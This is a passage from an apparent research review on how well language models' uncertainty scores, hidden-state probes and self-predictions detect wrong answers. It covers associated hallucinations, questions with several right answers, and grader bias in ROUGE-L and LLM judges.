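Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, whichever model wrote it. So the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. They used only the top three models in each family.

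| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that the model wrote before deciding and that the other models didn't have. This can't explain the result for Gemma 3, which doesn't write such reasoning and had the smallest advantage.

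Other experiments give conflicting results on whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They collected examples of unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to test what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how such edits would affect themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other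 model predicted its own.

Even a clear advantage in predicting behaviour would not show that a model knows when it is right. Behaviour depends only on the model and its input, while correctness also depends on the world. A forecast of success has to combine both:

P(correct | question) = Σ P(the model answers a) × P(a is right)

where the sum is over the possible answers a. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, and its hidden state reveals these frequencies exactly. If the model also considers Canberra 60% likely to be right and Sydney 40%, its forecast is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An outside model that knows the capital and has seen a record of the answers would correctly forecast 0.60. Privileged access helps with the first factor, but a more knowledgeable outsider does better on the second, as Qwen probably did when it judged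 Llama's answers in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

A probe trained on correctness can also detect whether the model judges its answer correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then gives a probability of 0.86 that this is correct. Lu collected wrong answers that models judged correct and right answers that they judged incorrect, from four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu then tested a simple correctness direction learned from mathematics on questions about film actors, and the reverse. In all eight tests, the direction tended to score the wrong answers above the right ones. Lu selected these cases because the model's judgement was wrong, so they don't show how well such probes work on ordinary answers. But the signal that carries over between subjects is mostly the model's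 own judgement, which another model might be able to correct.

### Which choices depend on the answer

Privileged access matters most to someone choosing between two similarly accurate models. The choice makes a difference only when one model would be right and the other wrong, so shared knowledge of which questions are hard doesn't help. On Moran and Whiting's evidence, sending each question to whichever model states more confidence would barely improve accuracy. Probes on the models' own hidden states might do slightly better on factual questions, but with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57, any gain would be small. If the models differ greatly in accuracy or cost, a router can save money without privileged access, because it only needs to recognise the questions that the cheaper model can handle.

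This question also matters to anyone who has to check a commercial model without access to its hidden states. If those states held a lot of information that outsiders couldn't recover, an outside check would be much weaker. In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, using another model of similar size to read the question usually worked as well across a whole test set as using the model's own hidden states.

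Someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer can use any score that separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the model knows more about its own correctness than another model can. Using the model's own hidden state may take less compute, even if that state contains nothing unique, because an outside model would need a separate pass. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer a probe on that state to a small text classifier, but not necessarily to a probe on another large model's hidden state.

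An outside model can also help because it makes different mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) combined a model's hidden states with those of a second model that checks its answers. In all three model families tested, this improved detection of errors that the first model repeats every time it answers.

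## When does low uncertainty fail to mean a correct answer?

The clearest failure is an error that the model repeats every time it answers. Suppose a model answers Sydney in all ten samples when asked for Australia's capital. The semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten answers were Canberra. More samples don't help, because they only give a better estimate of how often the model answers Sydney. Even if the model answers Sydney only 95% of the time, all ten samples will be Sydney in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰).

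*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how often a model's confident answers can be wrong when each question has one right answer. If "confident" means that the model gives the answer's meaning a probability of at least 0.95, then when a confident answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.05. The model's loss on that question is therefore at least −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 nats. If the average loss is 0.3 nats and half of the questions get confident answers, at most 0.3 / (0.5 × 3.0) = 20% of the confident answers can be wrong. The limit applies only to averages, so it doesn't show which confident answers are wrong, and it is weak for a model with a high average loss.

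A model's hidden state sometimes shows signs of uncertainty even when its sampled answers agree. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the samples of a very small Qwen model agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, but its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. Whether the hidden state shows such signs seems to depend on how the error arises.

### Errors that look like knowledge

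*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) separates errors that draw on something the model has learned about the subject from errors that don't. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near Chicago, where he lived and worked, may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The paper calls this an associated hallucination. If a model knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the hallucination is unassociated, because her name had little influence on the answer.

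They gave two small base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To classify the errors, they blocked attention to the person's name, so that later tokens could get no information from it, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for right answers. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six was associated.

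When a model recalls a fact, its early layers build up information about the subject at the tokens of the name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and later layers extract the answer. Llama produced associated errors through the same process. By layer 25, the hidden states at the last token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, both among right answers and among associated errors, because information about each person had made them differ. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Among unassociated errors the average was about 0.5, because those states mostly reflected the shared wording of the prompts.

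The next table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers in Llama.

| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
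| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes behind the first column had 1,000 associated errors to learn from, so a lack of examples doesn't explain their poor results. Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After Llama was trained to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That is about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly.

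An average over all errors can hide this weakness. If one error in six is associated, the two AUROCs for agreement among samples combine to about 0.80, which looks good. The share of associated errors also depends on the subject. About 1% of Llama's errors were associated for the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, compared with 29% for those with the most.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and much less whether its answer is true. Their definition may account for part of the result. Blocking the name changes the output most when the name had led the model to concentrate its probability on a few answers, so the definition probably selects confident errors. Token probability would then almost automatically fail to detect them. The hidden-state result is harder to explain this way. But an AUROC of 0.69 is well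 above chance, so the hidden state contains some information about truth. The evidence also comes from two small models and four kinds of fact.

Estimates made before the model answers fail in the same way. The probes used hidden states from the prompt, and an outside assessor might use a person's popularity as a cue. An assessor who has learned that a model does well on famous people will be most confident about questions on them, where associated errors make up the largest share of the mistakes.

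### When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives another

Some wrong answers are easier to detect from the model's hidden states. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained a linear probe to pick the right option from the hidden state just before the model chose one. The table compares the probe's choices with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

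| Benchmark | Model accuracy | Probe accuracy | Same option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 62.1% |
| BBQ (age stereotypes) | 59.9% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, as multiple choice | 32.6% | 36.7% | 53.7% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 54.7% | 54.9% | 91.1% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 75.7% | 75.7% | 96.4% |

The probe did much better than the model on misconceptions and stereotypes but hardly better on tests of knowledge. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge that the model fails to use. They also found that the directions for the right option and the chosen option are far apart in the later layers, and that shifting the hidden state to align them improved accuracy.

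However, the probe learned from the benchmark's own answer key and may have picked up patterns specific to that benchmark. On about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the answer can't be determined. Llama chose this option 13% to 27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe could learn that this option is often correct on BBQ without finding any knowledge about the particular question. Tests of knowledge have no such pattern, which would explain why the probe brought no gain on them. But the directions partly transferred to other tasks that need similar skills, and to questions without options, so patterns specific to one benchmark are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

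This gap could help predict success before the model answers. The TruthfulQA figures imply that Llama was right on at least 77% of the questions where it chose the same option as the probe, and on at most 24% of those where they differed. A second probe can predict the model's choice from the same hidden state, often with over 90% accuracy, so a system could detect a disagreement before the model answers. Training the first probe would require graded questions of the same kind.

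These results make it risky to say that a model "regards" an answer as correct, because that could mean that the model gives the answer every time, that it assigns the answer a high P(True), or that a probe can find the answer in the hidden state. On TruthfulQA, the answer the model gives and the one the probe finds often differ. With associated errors, the hidden state looks much like the state behind a right answer, but this shows only that the model used the same process of recall. Naming the measurement is clearer, for instance by saying that the model gave a probability of 0.9 to "true".

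Different measures of a model's confidence agree poorly. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) compared how often models kept their answers when asked to reconsider, how confident they said they were, and their token probabilities. Token probability only partly explained the other two measures, and the wording of the request to reconsider affected how often models changed their answers. Pawitan and Holmes concluded that the models of the time had no internally coherent sense of confidence.

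Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found similar disagreement between methods on science questions answered by Qwen2.5-32B. They took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, then divided the number flagged by both methods by the number flagged by either. The result for semantic entropy and P(True) was 0.08, only slightly above the 0.05 or so expected from two random selections. Low overlap doesn't show which method is wrong, and each could find real errors that the other misses.

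Chen, Da and colleagues argue that most current methods measure only whether a model is consistent. They consider the objection that uncertainty should describe a model's belief, so that high confidence in a firmly held error is accurate. They reply that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge these scores against correctness. This reply is convincing for anyone who has to decide whether to use an answer, though a measure of belief can still be useful for studying the model. Among other remedies, they propose methods trained on graded answers, but Cheang and colleagues trained probes this way and the probes still detected associated errors poorly.

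### High uncertainty without error

Conversely, uncertainty can be high even when every answer the model gives is correct, because some questions have several right answers. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might answer Royalists half the time and Parliamentarians half the time. Its semantic entropy is then 0.69 nats, although both answers are correct. A model that splits its answers equally between Canberra and Sydney when asked for Australia's capital has the same entropy but is wrong half the time. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the probabilities of a model's answers can distinguish these two situations.

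*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how much this matters in practice, using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, and one leaves out so much context that the model should ask for clarification. The study tests 16 methods of measuring uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives average prediction rejection ratios, which measure how well rejecting the most uncertain answers removes errors (0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect).

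| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Answer probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |

All 16 methods did worse on average on questions with several right answers and on unclear questions. Having several right answers made correct responses look uncertain. When a question was unclear, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. Unclear questions are therefore another case where low uncertainty doesn't mean a correct answer. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only methods that don't need token probabilities, also found that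 the methods did worse on these kinds of questions.

Tomov and colleagues report a larger drop in how well uncertainty scores work when questions have several right answers. They used Wikipedia to estimate how common each right answer is. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, for example, the estimates were 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They tested whether uncertainty scores could rank questions by how far the model's answers departed from these frequencies. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked a random pair of questions correctly 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. On two sets of questions with several right answers, the range fell to 52% to 59% for one set and 57% to 67% for the other.

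But a model that always answers "heat" is always right, even though its answers are very far from matching these frequencies. The near-random results therefore concern how well a model reproduces a distribution of answers, which may not matter to someone who needs a single correct answer. *Why Don't You Know?* graded correctness directly and found a smaller loss.

Tomov and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the question, before the model answered. Linear probes scored between 65% and 75% on TriviaQA, but only between 56% and 65% on the other two sets. The same caution applies, because the probes were trained to predict the departure from the estimated frequencies. A pre-answer method that predicts how varied the answers will be, such as a semantic entropy probe, still has trouble with questions that have several right answers. A forecast trained on success, such as P(IK),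 can avoid this problem, because any right answer counts as a success and the forecast can learn that such questions are easy.

An unclear question might be easier to catch before answering, since the question itself lacks the needed context. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that uncertainty scores predict errors better when combined with a signal of ambiguity, although its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) instead uses ten answers to each question to try to attribute their disagreement to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. It checks the diagnosis by clarifying the question. If the model's uncertainty then drops sharply, ambiguity was probably the cause. This check is useful because a question that annotators call ambiguous may not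 be ambiguous to the model.

### Errors in the grading

Researchers identify all these failures by comparing uncertainty scores with grades, and the grades can be wrong too. ROUGE-L, a common grader, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Its F1 version combines the fraction of the answer's words that match and the fraction of the reference's words that do. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" matches on one of its seven words and gets an F1 of 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.3, which several studies use, ROUGE-L marks this correct answer wrong. If the reference is "King George VI", the wrong answer "King George V" gets 0.67 and is marked correct.

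*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) graded the same answers with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini as a judge. For Mistral-7B on a set of real search queries, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE-L and 0.584 with the judge. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same queries, effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the hidden states spread over, had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy with ROUGE-L (0.825 against 0.778) but a lower one with the judge (0.632 against 0.742).

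Human annotators agreed much more with the judge than with ROUGE-L on 200 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. But Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so ROUGE-L may be more reliable on ordinary answers.

Santilli and colleagues prove that a ranking of methods becomes biased when the grader's errors correlate with a method's scores. For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. Method A gives a high score to 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, whatever their length. Method B gives a high score to every short answer and a low score to every long one. The grader marks every long answer wrong.

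| Answers | Number | High score from A | High score from B | Biased grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 30 | 24 | 30 | Right |
| Long and right | 30 | 24 | 0 | Wrong |
| Short and wrong | 10 | 2 | 10 | Wrong |
| Long and wrong | 30 | 6 | 0 | Wrong |

When a method gives only two scores, its AUROC is (1 + h − w) / 2, where h is the share of right answers that get the high score and w is the share of wrong answers that get it. With the true grades, the AUROC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.80 for A and (1 + 0.5 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.63 for B. With the biased grades, only the 30 short right answers count as right. A gives a high score to 80% of those and to 32 of the 70 answers graded wrong, so its AUROC falls to 0.67. B gives a high score to all 30 and to 10 of the 70, so its AUROC rises to 0.93.

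If the grader instead marks a random half of the right answers as wrong, it makes just as many mistakes, but A still scores higher than B, 0.67 to 0.57.

Using a language model as the judge reduces the length bias but can introduce other biases. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the confidence scores, its mistakes may affect both, which would make the scores look better than they are. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

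Biased grades affect pre-answer estimates as well. A probe that makes its estimate before the answer is written can still learn which questions tend to get long answers. If it is trained on grades that penalise length, it will partly predict length, and testing it with the same grader will then overstate its accuracy. Chen, Da and colleagues suggest testing every method first on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where running the code or comparing a number shows whether the answer is right.
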